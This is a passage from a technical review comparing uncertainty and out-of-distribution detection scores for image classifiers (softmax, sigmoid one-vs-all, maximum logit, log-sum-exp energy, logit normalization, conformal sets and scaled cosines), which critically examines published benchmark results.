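*Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) reports that sigmoid networks give unfamiliar inputs lower confidence than softmax networks do. Wójcik and colleagues measured this on a larger scale with SLOVA, their one-vs-all classifier. They trained SLOVA and softmax networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, then measured each network's average confidence on each of four unfamiliar image sets. SLOVA's average was lower in all twelve cases. When trained on CIFAR-10, SLOVA averaged 0.64 on both SVHN and CIFAR-100, compared with 0.80 and 0.76 for softmax.

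These averages do not show that SLOVA detects unfamiliar inputs better. Halving every confidence score would halve the averages without changing the AUROC. SLOVA multiplies numbers below one, so it also lowers confidence on familiar images, but the experiment's reported results do not include the size of that decrease.

The largest drop, from 0.88 to 0.10 for the CIFAR-100 network on ImageNet photographs, is also hard to interpret. Wójcik and colleagues scaled those photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, and all the other images were 32 by 32, so the size alone may have made them unusual for the network. They also changed the learning rate and weight penalty for the sigmoid networks to avoid losing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the sigmoid network's error rate was 7.7%, compared with 8.9% for softmax, so some of the difference may come from better training.

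Wójcik and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for SLOVA. As an input to a ReLU network is scaled up, each sigmoid tends to zero or one. If each of the K sigmoids were equally likely to tend to either value, independently of the others, the largest would tend to one with probability 1 − 1/2ᴷ. The SLOVA score would tend to one only if exactly one sigmoid did. They give the probability of this as 1/2ᴷ, but it should be K/2ᴷ, because that sigmoid could belong to any of the K classes. For ten classes, this is about 1% instead of 0.1%, still far below the 99.9% for the largest sigmoid.

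The independence assumption matters more than this slip. If a network has two classes whose weight vectors point in opposite directions, one sigmoid tends to 1 and the other to 0 as the input moves far away in almost any direction. The SLOVA score then tends to 1, as softmax confidence does.

### Apple leaves and outlier images

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Devesh Shah tested detection on a practical task, classifying photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as showing one of four diseases. Shah trained a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on about 8,500 leaf photographs and then tested it on images of cars, textures and flowers. Shah also trained some versions on 1,600 outlier images from ImageNet-O, none of which came from the three test sets.

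| Training and score | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | Flowers accepted (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, maximum softmax probability | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 100% |
| Same network, log-sum-exp score | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 | 99.6% |
| Sigmoids, largest sigmoid | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 | 74.5% |
| Softmax, uniform outputs on outliers | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 84.7% |
| Softmax, energy fine-tuning on outliers | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 21.2% |
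| Sigmoids with a sixth class for outliers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.1% |

Replacing softmax with sigmoids raised the AUROC by 38 points on flowers and 27 on cars without any outlier images. Accuracy averaged over the classes rose from 93.4% to 94.2%. Shah suggests considering sigmoids as a stronger default baseline.

The softmax baseline is unusually weak here too. Its AUROC of 0.415 on flowers means that the network was usually more confident about a flower than about a leaf, which is worse than guessing. The text also gives a different AUROC for softmax on flowers, 0.58, which is about 1 − 0.415, so one of the two figures may have been calculated with the score reversed. If 0.58 is correct, the gain from sigmoids is 21 points instead of 38. All the figures come from one small network design with limited tuning and have no error bars.

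The log-sum-exp score uses the logits of the softmax-trained network without retraining. It gained only 3 points on cars and almost nothing on textures, and it lost a point on flowers, though Shah calls it a meaningful improvement. The gain from sigmoids therefore depended on retraining the network, not just on undoing softmax's normalization.

The softmax network's features did contain useful information. Measuring how far an image's features were from those of the five nearest training examples gave an AUROC of 0.81 on flowers, slightly better than the sigmoids. Anyone who already has a softmax network could use this kind of distance instead of training a new network.

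Training on outlier images helped much more than changing the output function. Energy fine-tuning, which trains the network to give leaves high log-sum-exp scores and outliers low ones, reduced the share of accepted flowers to 21% and lowered accuracy by about one point. A network trained to give uniform softmax outputs on outliers had a better AUROC on flowers than one with plain sigmoids, but it accepted more flowers at the 95% threshold.

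Sigmoids with a sixth class for outliers gave the best result by far. Shah treats it as an upper bound because the method needs labelled outliers from the start of training. This is a weak reason to discount the result, since energy fine-tuning uses the same 1,600 images and also needs them labelled as outliers. A more serious concern is that the result may not hold for a broader task. Apple leaves look much alike, so 1,600 varied images may be enough to teach a network what is not an apple leaf, but not enough to teach it what falls outside a thousand ordinary classes.

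### Hundreds of classes

The clearest negative result comes from Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* They trained a ResNet-18 on 500 of the ImageNet classes and another on 217 classes of Places, a collection of scenes. For each, they used random noise, images from the other dataset and the remaining classes of the same dataset as unfamiliar inputs. The AUROCs are averages over five runs:

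| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Softmax | Sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Noise | 0.976 | 0.998 |
| ImageNet | Places | 0.823 | 0.737 |
| ImageNet | Other ImageNet classes | 0.785 | 0.698 |
| Places | Noise | 0.758 | 0.999 |
| Places | ImageNet | 0.604 | 0.636 |
| Places | Other Places classes | 0.589 | 0.639 |

Sigmoids detected noise better than softmax whether the network was trained on ImageNet or Places. On real photographs, they were about nine points worse with ImageNet as training data and three to five points better with Places, although neither output worked well with Places. The softmax network classified only 55% of the familiar scenes correctly, and Roady and colleagues observe that detection by output confidence tends to be poor when accuracy is low. Some researchers recommend separate thresholds for each class with sigmoids, but these lowered the ImageNet-trained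 network's AUROC on the Places images further, from 0.737 to 0.665.

The sigmoid network may have been at a disadvantage in this study. Roady and colleagues used SGD with the same learning rate for both losses, and Wightman and colleagues later had trouble getting binary cross-entropy to converge with SGD on ImageNet. Roady and colleagues also reduced the weight of the negative examples, which does not change how the ideal outputs rank inputs but can affect what the network learns in practice.

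They also trained a small network with two features on MNIST digits and plotted where pictures of clothing landed. Most landed near the origin, not in the distant regions where the limit theorems predict high confidence. Roady and colleagues argue that one-vs-all training makes the features of known classes more compact but does not directly affect where unfamiliar inputs land.

Training with background images raised the ImageNet network's softmax AUROC from 0.823 to 0.910 on Places images, but only from 0.785 to 0.795 on the hidden ImageNet classes, which are the harder test. This network's background images also came from Places, so the larger gain is partly a result of training on similar pictures.

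### Open-set recognition and the shared scale

In open-set recognition, the unfamiliar inputs are usually classes that the experimenter has held back from the same dataset or a similar one. Li and colleagues, who had earlier found that binary cross-entropy gives much higher uniform accuracy, compared the two losses on four such tests:

| Test | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, binary cross-entropy | OSCR, cross-entropy | OSCR, binary cross-entropy |
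|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| SVHN | 94.3 | 95.1 | 92.4 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.2 | 85.8 | 81.9 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR+50 | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.7 | 88.5 |

CIFAR+50 normally uses four CIFAR-10 classes for training and 50 CIFAR-100 classes as unfamiliar inputs. OSCR, the open-set classification rate, is like AUROC except that a familiar image counts as a success only if the network also labels it correctly. Binary cross-entropy scores higher on both measures in all four tests, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. Li and colleagues give no error bars, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, although all the differences are in the same direction.

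Both networks in each pair used features and weight vectors of length one. The product of two such vectors is a cosine, so before the bias the logit can only vary between −γ and γ, where γ is a fixed scale factor:

zₖ = γ cos θₖ + bₖ

The scale factor is necessary because cosines alone are too close together for softmax to give an output near one. With ten classes in the ideal geometry, a perfect example has a cosine of 1 with its own class and −1/9 with every other class. If the biases are equal, its softmax output is 0.25 with γ = 1 and almost exactly one with γ = 32, the value used in these tests.

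Using the same scale factor for both losses can favor either one, depending on its value. In a separate experiment on ordinary CIFAR-10 classification, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with each loss at various scale factors γ. With γ = 2, test accuracy was 79.0% with cross-entropy and 76.8% with binary cross-entropy. With γ = 32, it was 77.8% with cross-entropy and 81.7% with binary cross-entropy, although both networks classified all the training images correctly. Binary cross-entropy also grouped the features of each class more tightly at this scale.

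The open-set tests used a scale of 32, which Li and colleagues chose from practical experience. Binary cross-entropy also had the advantage in ordinary classification at that scale, so some of its open-set lead may come from better features in general. Choosing the best scale for each loss separately could narrow the lead. Li and colleagues attribute the lead to the biases, which act as common thresholds for familiar and unfamiliar scores, but the open-set results do not separate the effect of the biases from that of better features.

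### Which tests the studies ran

The six studies with numerical comparisons cover different combinations of calibration, error detection and out-of-distribution detection:

| Study | Calibration | Error detection | Out-of-distribution detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padhy and colleagues | Clean and corrupted inputs | Only mixed with unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
| Wójcik and colleagues | Clean and corrupted images | No | Average confidence only |
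| Mucsányi and colleagues | Clean images | Log score | AUROC for corrupted images |
| Shah | No | No | AUROC and FPR95 |
| Roady and colleagues | No | No | AUROC |
| Li and colleagues | No | Only as part of OSCR | AUROC and OSCR |

Mucsányi and colleagues call corrupted ImageNet photographs out-of-distribution, although their labels are still correct. Sigmoids detected these photographs better than softmax did, but the best AUROC at the mildest level of corruption was only 0.64. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the two generally performed about equally well.

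There is less evidence about error detection than about the other tasks. Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well each network's confidence predicted whether its answer was right, and sigmoids did better than softmax on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. But they used a log score, which depends on calibration as well as ranking, so their result does not show whether sigmoids are better at giving mistakes lower confidence than correct answers. None of the six studies reports an AUROC for error detection, which would measure the ranking alone.

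## Raw logits as uncertainty signals

A confidence score can also come straight from the logits. The usual choices are the maximum logit and the log-sum-exp score, and both are closely related to softmax confidence. The largest softmax output is exp(z_max) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

z_max = log(maximum softmax probability) + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

so the maximum logit is the log of the softmax confidence plus the log-sum-exp score. Here are the values for the two photographs that softmax and sigmoids ranked in opposite orders:

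| Logits | Maximum logit | Log of maximum softmax probability | Log-sum-exp score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4.5, 0 | 5 | −0.48 | 5.48 |
| 1, −3, −3 | 1 | −0.04 | 1.04 |

The log of the softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between the logits, and it is higher for (1, −3, −3) than for (5, 4.5, 0). The log-sum-exp score also rises with the common level of the logits, and it is much higher for (5, 4.5, 0). The maximum logit is the sum of these two quantities. It ranks the two vectors in the same order as the log-sum-exp score because their log-sum-exp scores differ by 4.44 and their log probabilities by only 0.44. With K classes, the log of the softmax confidence lies between −log K and 0, so the maximum logit and the log-sum-exp score differ by at most log K, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for 1,000.

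The three scores respond differently to a strong competing class. Raising the second logit of (5, 4.5, 0) to 4.9 lowers the softmax confidence from 0.62 to 0.52, leaves the maximum logit at 5 and raises the log-sum-exp score from 5.48 to 5.65. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that the best score depended on the network, with softmax confidence doing best on a ResNet-50d, the log-sum-exp score on a MobileNetV3 and the maximum logit on a Swin Transformer.

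### Free energy and data density

Liu and colleagues proposed the log-sum-exp score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They call its negative the free energy, a term from physics, where states with lower energy are more probable. If the energy of input x with class y is −z_y, the corresponding joint density is

p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z

Summing over the classes and taking the logarithm gives

log p(x) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − log Z

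Z is a total over all possible inputs. Nobody can compute it for images, but *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that it is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking. A high log-sum-exp score would then mean that the input is common in the training data. Liu and colleagues describe energy scores as "provably aligned with the density of inputs".

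Cross-entropy does not train this density. Adding a constant c(x) to all of an input's logits, even a different constant for each input, leaves the loss unchanged but multiplies p(x) by exp(c(x)). For example, subtracting each input's log-sum-exp score from its logits would leave every softmax output the same but make every log-sum-exp score zero, so the implied density would be uniform. Other shifts would produce any other density from the same predictions.

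In practice, training constrains these shifts. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, studied the sum of the last layer's weights over all classes for each feature. Cross-entropy does not affect this sum, so it keeps its random initial value unless weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, shrinks it exponentially. The sums measured in a VGG-16 network trained on TinyImageNet closely followed the predicted curves. After about 39,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.1, the sum falls to 14% of its initial value with a weight decay of 0.0005, and to 68% with a weight decay of 0.0001. These results apply to SGD. With AdamW, the sums can drift because it rescales each weight's gradient separately.

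The initial sum also matters little when there are many classes, because the average of 1,000 random weights is typically about 32 times smaller than a single one. As the sums approach zero, the average logit becomes nearly the same for every input, which leaves little room for an arbitrary shift. If that average is exactly zero, the softmax outputs even determine the log-sum-exp score:

log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) = −(1/K) Σⱼ log softmaxⱼ

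If a network's logits always have the same average, the full list of softmax outputs determines the logits, and information is lost only by keeping just the largest output. Such a network could not produce both (5, 4.5, 0) and (1, −3, −3), since their averages differ, but the maximum logit and softmax confidence can still rank two inputs differently. For example, the logits (3, 2.5, −5.5) have a higher maximum than (2, −1, −1) but give a lower softmax confidence.

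This answers the objection that the level of the logits is arbitrary, but the log-sum-exp score still does not give a density of the training data. In the ReLU networks that Hein and colleagues analyzed, if the last-layer weights sum to zero, at least one logit grows without limit as the input moves away in almost any direction. The implied density would therefore also grow without limit far from the data, and its normalizing constant Z would be infinite.

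Liu and colleagues also argue that training lowers the free energy of familiar inputs. For a small gradient step taken directly on one example's logits, the log-sum-exp score changes in proportion to

softmax_y − Σₖ softmaxₖ²

where y is the correct class. This is never negative if the network classifies the example correctly. For the logits (2, 1, 0) it is 0.155 if the correct answer is "cat" and −0.42 if it is "horse". So training does tend to raise the score on examples the network gets right, but the argument does not cover unfamiliar inputs, whose scores depend on the features they happen to share with the training data.

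The log-sum-exp score still worked well in their tests. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, using it instead of softmax confidence lowered the average FPR95 over six unfamiliar image sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the sets, textures and house numbers.

Energy fine-tuning, the method Shah used on apple leaves, does give the level of the logits a meaning, because it penalizes familiar inputs whose log-sum-exp score is below one margin and outliers whose score is above another. With a large collection of outlier images, it reduced the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for training softmax to give uniform outputs on outliers. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 47.6% and 58.1%.

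### Datasets with many similar classes

The maximum logit became a common baseline through the work of Hendrycks and colleagues, first posted in 2019 and revised in 2022. They compared it with softmax confidence on the same trained networks:

| Training data | Mean AUROC, softmax confidence | Mean AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| ImageNet | 85.2% | 87.2% |
| Places365 | 76.0% | 85.8% |

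Their explanation is that large datasets contain many classes that look alike, and softmax spreads probability among them. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives a photograph of a dog logits of 12 for two breeds and 0 for every other class. Its softmax confidence is 0.50. An unfamiliar image with one logit of 9 and the rest at 0 gets a higher softmax confidence, 0.89. The maximum logit (12 versus 9) and the log-sum-exp score (12.7 versus 9.1) both correctly rank the dog higher. CIFAR-10 has few classes that are easy to confuse, which would explain why the choice of score hardly matters there.

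The account also fits the 19.6% drop in AUROC from applying softmax to the multi-label MS-COCO network. In the same experiment, the average of all the logits had an AUROC of 55.5%, compared with 90.3% for the maximum. The useful information was evidently in the highest logit rather than in the overall level of the logits.

The mean gain on Places365 makes the maximum logit look more useful than it probably is in practice. The AUROC rose from 72% to 98% on computer-generated blobs and from 65% to 79% on textures, but only from 61% to 64% on photographs of scene types missing from the training data. Those photographs are probably the most similar to what a scene classifier would meet in use, and their FPR95 rose slightly, from 88% with softmax confidence to 89% with the maximum logit.

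Newer detectors often use the log-sum-exp score as a component. ReAct clips unusually large features and SCALE rescales the features, and both normally compute the log-sum-exp score afterwards. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, tested them on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that divides unfamiliar images into "near" (similar to the training data) and "far" (very different from it). For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence had AUROCs of 88.0% on near images and 90.7% on far images, compared with 87.1% and 90.4% for ReAct and 82.6% and 86.5% for SCALE. KNN, which uses distances between features, reached 90.6% and 93.0%. However, SCALE is strong on ImageNet, and no method is best on every dataset.

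*TriScore* (2026) combines the log-sum-exp score with two other signals and corrects a different kind of offset. Some classes receive higher logits than others on familiar data even when the evidence is no stronger, so an unfamiliar input can get a high score just because it resembles one of those classes. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit on familiar data before computing the score. It subtracts the same values for every input, so it would not remove a common shift that varies between inputs.

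### Detecting the model's own mistakes

Softmax has a stronger theoretical justification than raw logits when the aim is to catch wrong answers on familiar inputs. If its outputs are the true class probabilities, the largest one is the chance that the predicted label is correct, and rejecting the predictions for which it is lowest is optimal. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, use this result, known as Chow's rule, to justify treating softmax confidence as the natural baseline. If the softmax outputs for the logits (5, 4.5, 0) and (1, −3, −3) are correct, the first prediction has a 62% chance of being right and the second 96%, even though the first has the higher maximum logit.

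Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured both abilities on networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. They compared correctly classified images first with misclassified ones and then with nine sets of unfamiliar images. These are the AUROCs, averaged over five training runs:

| Network | Mistakes, softmax confidence | Mistakes, log-sum-exp | Unfamiliar images, softmax confidence | Unfamiliar images, log-sum-exp |
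|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.41% | 82.05% | 91.00% | 92.06% |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.64% | 81.87% | 91.54% | 91.68% |
| DenseNet-121 | 90.30% | 82.12% | 91.44% | 90.92% |

The log-sum-exp score is about eight points worse at detecting mistakes on all three networks. On unfamiliar images, it is slightly better on two networks and slightly worse on the third. For the ResNet-50, it is better on images very different from the training data, such as tissue samples (99.1% versus 94.9%), but worse on related ImageNet classes (82.0% versus 85.6%).

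Xia and Bouganis explain that the log-sum-exp score usually looks better in detection benchmarks because it gives misclassified images values closer to those of correctly classified ones. But this also means that more wrong answers are accepted, so it doesn't help a user who wants to reject both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs.

They therefore keep softmax confidence p as the main score and add a second signal that measures only unfamiliarity. If the second signal is u standard deviations above its average on familiar data, the combined score is

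−(1 − p)(1 + exp(−(u + 3)))

For a typical input, u is near 0 and the last factor is 1.05, so the ranking is almost the same as with softmax alone. At u = −5 the factor is 8.4, and an input with a softmax confidence of 0.95 scores the same as a typical input with a confidence of 0.60. In one version, the second signal is how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. On the ResNet-50, this version kept the AUROC for detecting mistakes at 90.4% and raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 91.0% to 92.6%. A remaining weakness is that the second signal has no effect when p rounds to exactly 1.

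Softmax confidence is not always good at catching mistakes, though. Cattelan and Silva examined 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet and found many whose softmax confidence was much worse at this than their accuracy would suggest. One of the worst, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not get below an error rate of 5% however many low-confidence predictions it rejected. Their remedy subtracts each input's average logit, divides the result by its length and takes the largest value:

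score = max(z − mean(z)) / ‖z − mean(z)‖

The length can be Euclidean or a variant chosen on held-out data. With this score, the same network reached a 2% error rate while still answering 55.3% of inputs. The Euclidean version gives 0.47 for (5, 4.5, 0) and 0.82 for (1, −3, −3), ranking them in the same order as softmax confidence. Both this score and the raw maximum logit use the largest logit, but only this score stays the same when all the logits are shifted by the same amount or multiplied by a positive number.

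*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) also criticizes softmax confidence because rescaling the logits can change which inputs a classifier rejects first. It recommends scores based on the margin between logits and reports that they are more reliable under moderate changes in the data. The simplest margin, the gap between the top two logits, is 0.5 for (5, 4.5, 0) and 4 for (1, −3, −3). Margins and normalized logits can therefore be better than softmax for detecting mistakes, but the evidence does not support using the maximum logit or the log-sum-exp score this way.

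### Scale, thresholds and ties

A raw logit has no fixed scale. A threshold of zero on the maximum logit would accept most digits in one cross-entropy network trained by Li and colleagues and reject most in another, although softmax confidence is about the same in both.

*Confidence estimation of classification based on the distribution of the neural network output layer* (Taha, Hennig and Knoth, 2022) found that thresholds did not transfer between models even when the gap between the two largest logits was normalized by the absolute value of their sum. Letting through only 10% of the errors required a threshold of 0.99 for a text model and 0.78 for an image model, though both had the same overall accuracy measure of 0.92. The models also had different tasks, so differences in their logits may not be the only cause.

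Another problem with their formula is that adding the same constant to every logit changes the score, because it changes the sum of the two logits but not the gap between them. The logits (2, 1, 0) score 0.33 and (6, 5, 4) score 0.09, although their softmax outputs are identical. Taha and colleagues state that the score always lies between 0 and 1, but it is 2 for the logits (1, −3, −3).

Turning a raw logit into a probability requires fitting a curve to labelled data, and that curve applies only to the same network and similar inputs. A detector that only needs to rank inputs does not need probabilities, and its user can choose the logit threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

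Raw logits also avoid the ties that occur when outputs round to exactly 1. In the common 16-bit format, a two-class softmax output does so once the top logit leads by about 8.3. Inputs with leads of 10 and 15 then tie, although the larger lead implies a chance of error about 150 times smaller. However, it is possible to avoid the ties and still rank inputs by softmax confidence, by computing its log-odds from the logits:

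log(p / (1 − p)) = z_max − log Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over the other classes

### Normalizing logits during training

Once a network classifies a training example correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy loss further just by making all the logits larger. LogitNorm, a training method from 2022, removes this incentive by dividing the logits by their length and a fixed temperature τ before applying softmax:

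zₖ / (τ‖z‖)

The network then has to improve the direction of the logit vector instead of its length. Ding and colleagues found that the method also pulls the features towards the origin and concentrates their variation in a few directions. It lowered accuracy slightly and worked poorly with some detection scores, including ReAct.

They replace the length with the average distance from the input's features to the boundaries between the predicted class m and every other class:

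D = average over k ≠ m of (z_m − zₖ) / ‖w_m − wₖ‖

Each term is the predicted class's lead over another class divided by the distance between their weight vectors. The extended method has no temperature to tune. The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence after each kind of training:

| Training data and unfamiliar images | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
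| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet, near | 76.0% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet, far | 85.2% | 91.5% | 93.2% |

Both methods help a lot with images very different from the training data. With images more similar to the training data, the gain is clear only on CIFAR-10. The table uses softmax confidence throughout, so the improvement on very different images comes from training, not from a switch to raw logits. This improvement is also larger than the difference Xia and Bouganis found between softmax confidence and the log-sum-exp score on unfamiliar images, which was about one point of average AUROC at most.

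The calibration results show why logits cannot be interpreted without knowing how the network was trained. On CIFAR-10, the extended version had an expected calibration error of 1.8% when Ding and colleagues divided the logits by D before softmax, but 26.7% when they did not. For LogitNorm, the error was 4.1% with its own scaling and 58.7% without. These large errors must be mainly underconfidence, because a network that is about 94% accurate can be overconfident by at most six points on average. Ordinary cross-entropy had an error of 3.3% with unscaled logits, so the figures do not support Ding and colleagues' claim that their method is best calibrated under every scaling.

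### Prediction sets adjusted by free energy

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single label and a confidence. The user chooses a coverage level, such as 90%. The method scores how poorly each possible label fits the input and includes every label whose score is at or below a threshold. It sets this threshold so that the correct label would have been included for about 90% of the held-out examples. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out data, the method guarantees that the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average.

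The scores usually come from softmax. In its simplest form, the APS method adds up the softmax outputs from the largest down to the label in question. For outputs of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the scores are 0.665 for "cat", 0.910 for "dog" and 1 for "horse". Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, multiply each score by a factor G that grows with the log-sum-exp score:

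G = log(1 + exp(β · log-sum-exp)) / β

With β = 1 and a log-sum-exp score above about 5, G is almost equal to that score. Multiplying the label scores by G is equivalent to dividing the threshold by G. If the threshold is 10, an input with a log-sum-exp score of 14 has an effective threshold of 0.71, and its set contains only "cat". With a score of 10.5, the effective threshold is 0.95 and the set also includes "dog". With a score of 8, the set includes all three animals. Inputs with the same softmax outputs can therefore get sets of different sizes. The coverage guarantee still holds because the method finds its threshold using the adjusted scores.

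The average number of labels in the APS sets for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet was:

| Coverage | Softmax only | With free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.60 | 1.66 |
| 95% | 3.99 | 3.84 |
| 97.5% | 11.72 | 10.11 |
| 99% | 39.08 | 32.93 |

The adjustment made the sets about 16% smaller at 99% coverage, where they are very large, and slightly larger at 90%. It helped more when the training data had many examples of some classes and few of others. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, it reduced the average set at 99% coverage from 45.1 labels to 34.8.

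Akhavan Attar and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-100 network on photographs of scenes from Places365. At 90% coverage, the adjustment increased the average APS set for these scenes from 6.2 labels to 86.8 out of 100, while sets for familiar images stayed at about 3.2. The increase is a clear warning that the images are unfamiliar, but its size depends on the scoring method. With RAPS and SAPS, two variants that rely more on the rank of each label, the sets for unfamiliar images grew only from about 3.7 to 5.5. None of these sets has a coverage guarantee for the scenes, because none of the 100 labels is correct for them.

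The theoretical argument for the adjustment is weaker than these results. Akhavan Attar and colleagues prove that free energy measures epistemic uncertainty because it rises in line with the negative log of the input's density, but they define that density from the free energy itself. They illustrate the argument with two CIFAR-100 photographs. The network correctly classifies one, with a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a log-sum-exp score of 32.5, and misclassifies the other, with a confidence of 0.998 and a score of 14.1. Xia and Bouganis's AUROC of 82% for detecting mistakes confirms that the log-sum-exp score contains information about difficulty, though less than softmax confidence does. The adjusted sets can benefit from the score because they combine it with softmax confidence.

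## Cosine similarities and other bounded scores

A logit has no upper limit because it grows with the length of the feature vector. Writing the logit in terms of the angle θₖ between the features and the weights of class k separates length from direction:

zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ ‖h‖ cos θₖ + bₖ

Here ‖h‖ and ‖wₖ‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The cosine of the angle between them, called the cosine similarity, is always between −1 and 1. In the first example of a last layer, with two features and no biases, the logits for cat, dog and horse were 3, 1 and −1. The product of the two lengths is 4.61 for each class, and dividing the logits by it gives cosines of 0.65, 0.22 and −0.22. Doubling both features doubles the logits and raises the softmax output for "cat" from 0.87 to 0.98, but the cosines stay the same.

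A score that uses only the cosine ignores the feature length, which scales an input's logits together, and the weight lengths and biases, which favor some classes over others for every input. This helps with extreme inputs because, in the ReLU networks that Hein and colleagues analyzed, scaling up an input eventually moves its features along a straight line, so their direction and the cosines approach a limit. But ignoring feature length also discards useful information when unfamiliar inputs have short feature vectors, as Pearce and colleagues found they often do.

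### From a cosine to a confidence

A cosine can be negative, so it is not a probability, and the usual output functions don't turn it into a useful one. The sigmoid of −1 is 0.27 and the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73. A perfect match would therefore get a confidence of only 0.73, and no class could ever get less than 0.27. In the ideal geometry with 1,000 classes, the correct class has a cosine of 1 and every other class has −1/999, so the sigmoid outputs add up to about 500. Softmax gives the correct class

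exp(1) / (exp(1) + 999 exp(−1/999)) = 0.003

which is barely more than the 0.001 that a uniform output would give it.

Networks that use cosines therefore multiply them by a scale s before applying softmax. The table shows the largest softmax output with 1,000 classes. In the last two rows, every class except the highest-scoring one has a cosine of 0.

| Cosine of the best class | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 20 | s = 50 |
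|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal geometry) | 0.003 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.129 | 0.957 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.052 | 0.957 |

A weak match with a cosine of 0.2 gets the same confidence at a scale of 50 as a perfect match at a scale of 10.

Many networks learn the scale along with their other weights. The cross-entropy loss for an example of class y changes with the scale at the rate

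∂L/∂s = Σₖ softmaxₖ cos θₖ − cos θ_y

The derivative of the loss with respect to the scale is negative whenever the correct class has the largest cosine, so training on examples the network already gets right increases the scale. A network that fits its training data better than new data ends up with a scale that is too large for the new data, which makes its confidence too high. The scale is the inverse of a temperature, so temperature scaling on held-out data corrects it directly.

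### Detectors based on cosines

Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, trained networks that predict a separate scale for each input:

s = exp(BN(wₛ · h + bₛ))

The weights wₛ and bias bₛ belong to an extra output, and BN is batch normalization, which standardizes a value across a batch of images. Softmax over the scaled cosines gives the class probabilities for training with cross-entropy. To detect unfamiliar inputs, the method drops the scale and uses only the largest cosine. These are the AUROCs for a Wide ResNet:

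| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Largest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Food-101 | 89.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.8% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Food-101 | 89.3% | 91.2% | 92.5% |

The Mahalanobis detector measures distances to the class centers in several layers. Its settings came from a sample of the unfamiliar images it then had to detect, an advantage a real user would not have. The cosine method has no such settings. It lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.0% to 78.5% on CIFAR-100, so Techapanurak and colleagues suggest keeping an ordinary network to predict the labels if this drop matters.

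They also noticed a black frame two pixels wide around the cropped TinyImageNet and LSUN pictures that Liang and colleagues distributed and many later studies used. Removing the frame from the TinyImageNet crops lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence from 84.5% to 80.9% for the CIFAR-100 network, so published results on these crops may be too favorable.

The cosine was not the only reason for the improvement. Techapanurak and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time and tested each network on resized TinyImageNet images:

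| Network | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logits | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| Ordinary logits, predicted scale | 95.7% | 88.7% |
| Cosines, fixed scale of 16 | 94.1% | 82.8% |
| Cosines, fixed scale of 32 | 96.5% | 89.0% |
| Cosines, fixed scale of 64 | 87.1% | 95.7% |
| Cosines, fixed scale of 128 | 62.0% | 94.8% |
| Cosines, predicted scale | 95.2% | 91.3% |
| Same, no weight penalty on the last layer | 97.7% | 95.8% |

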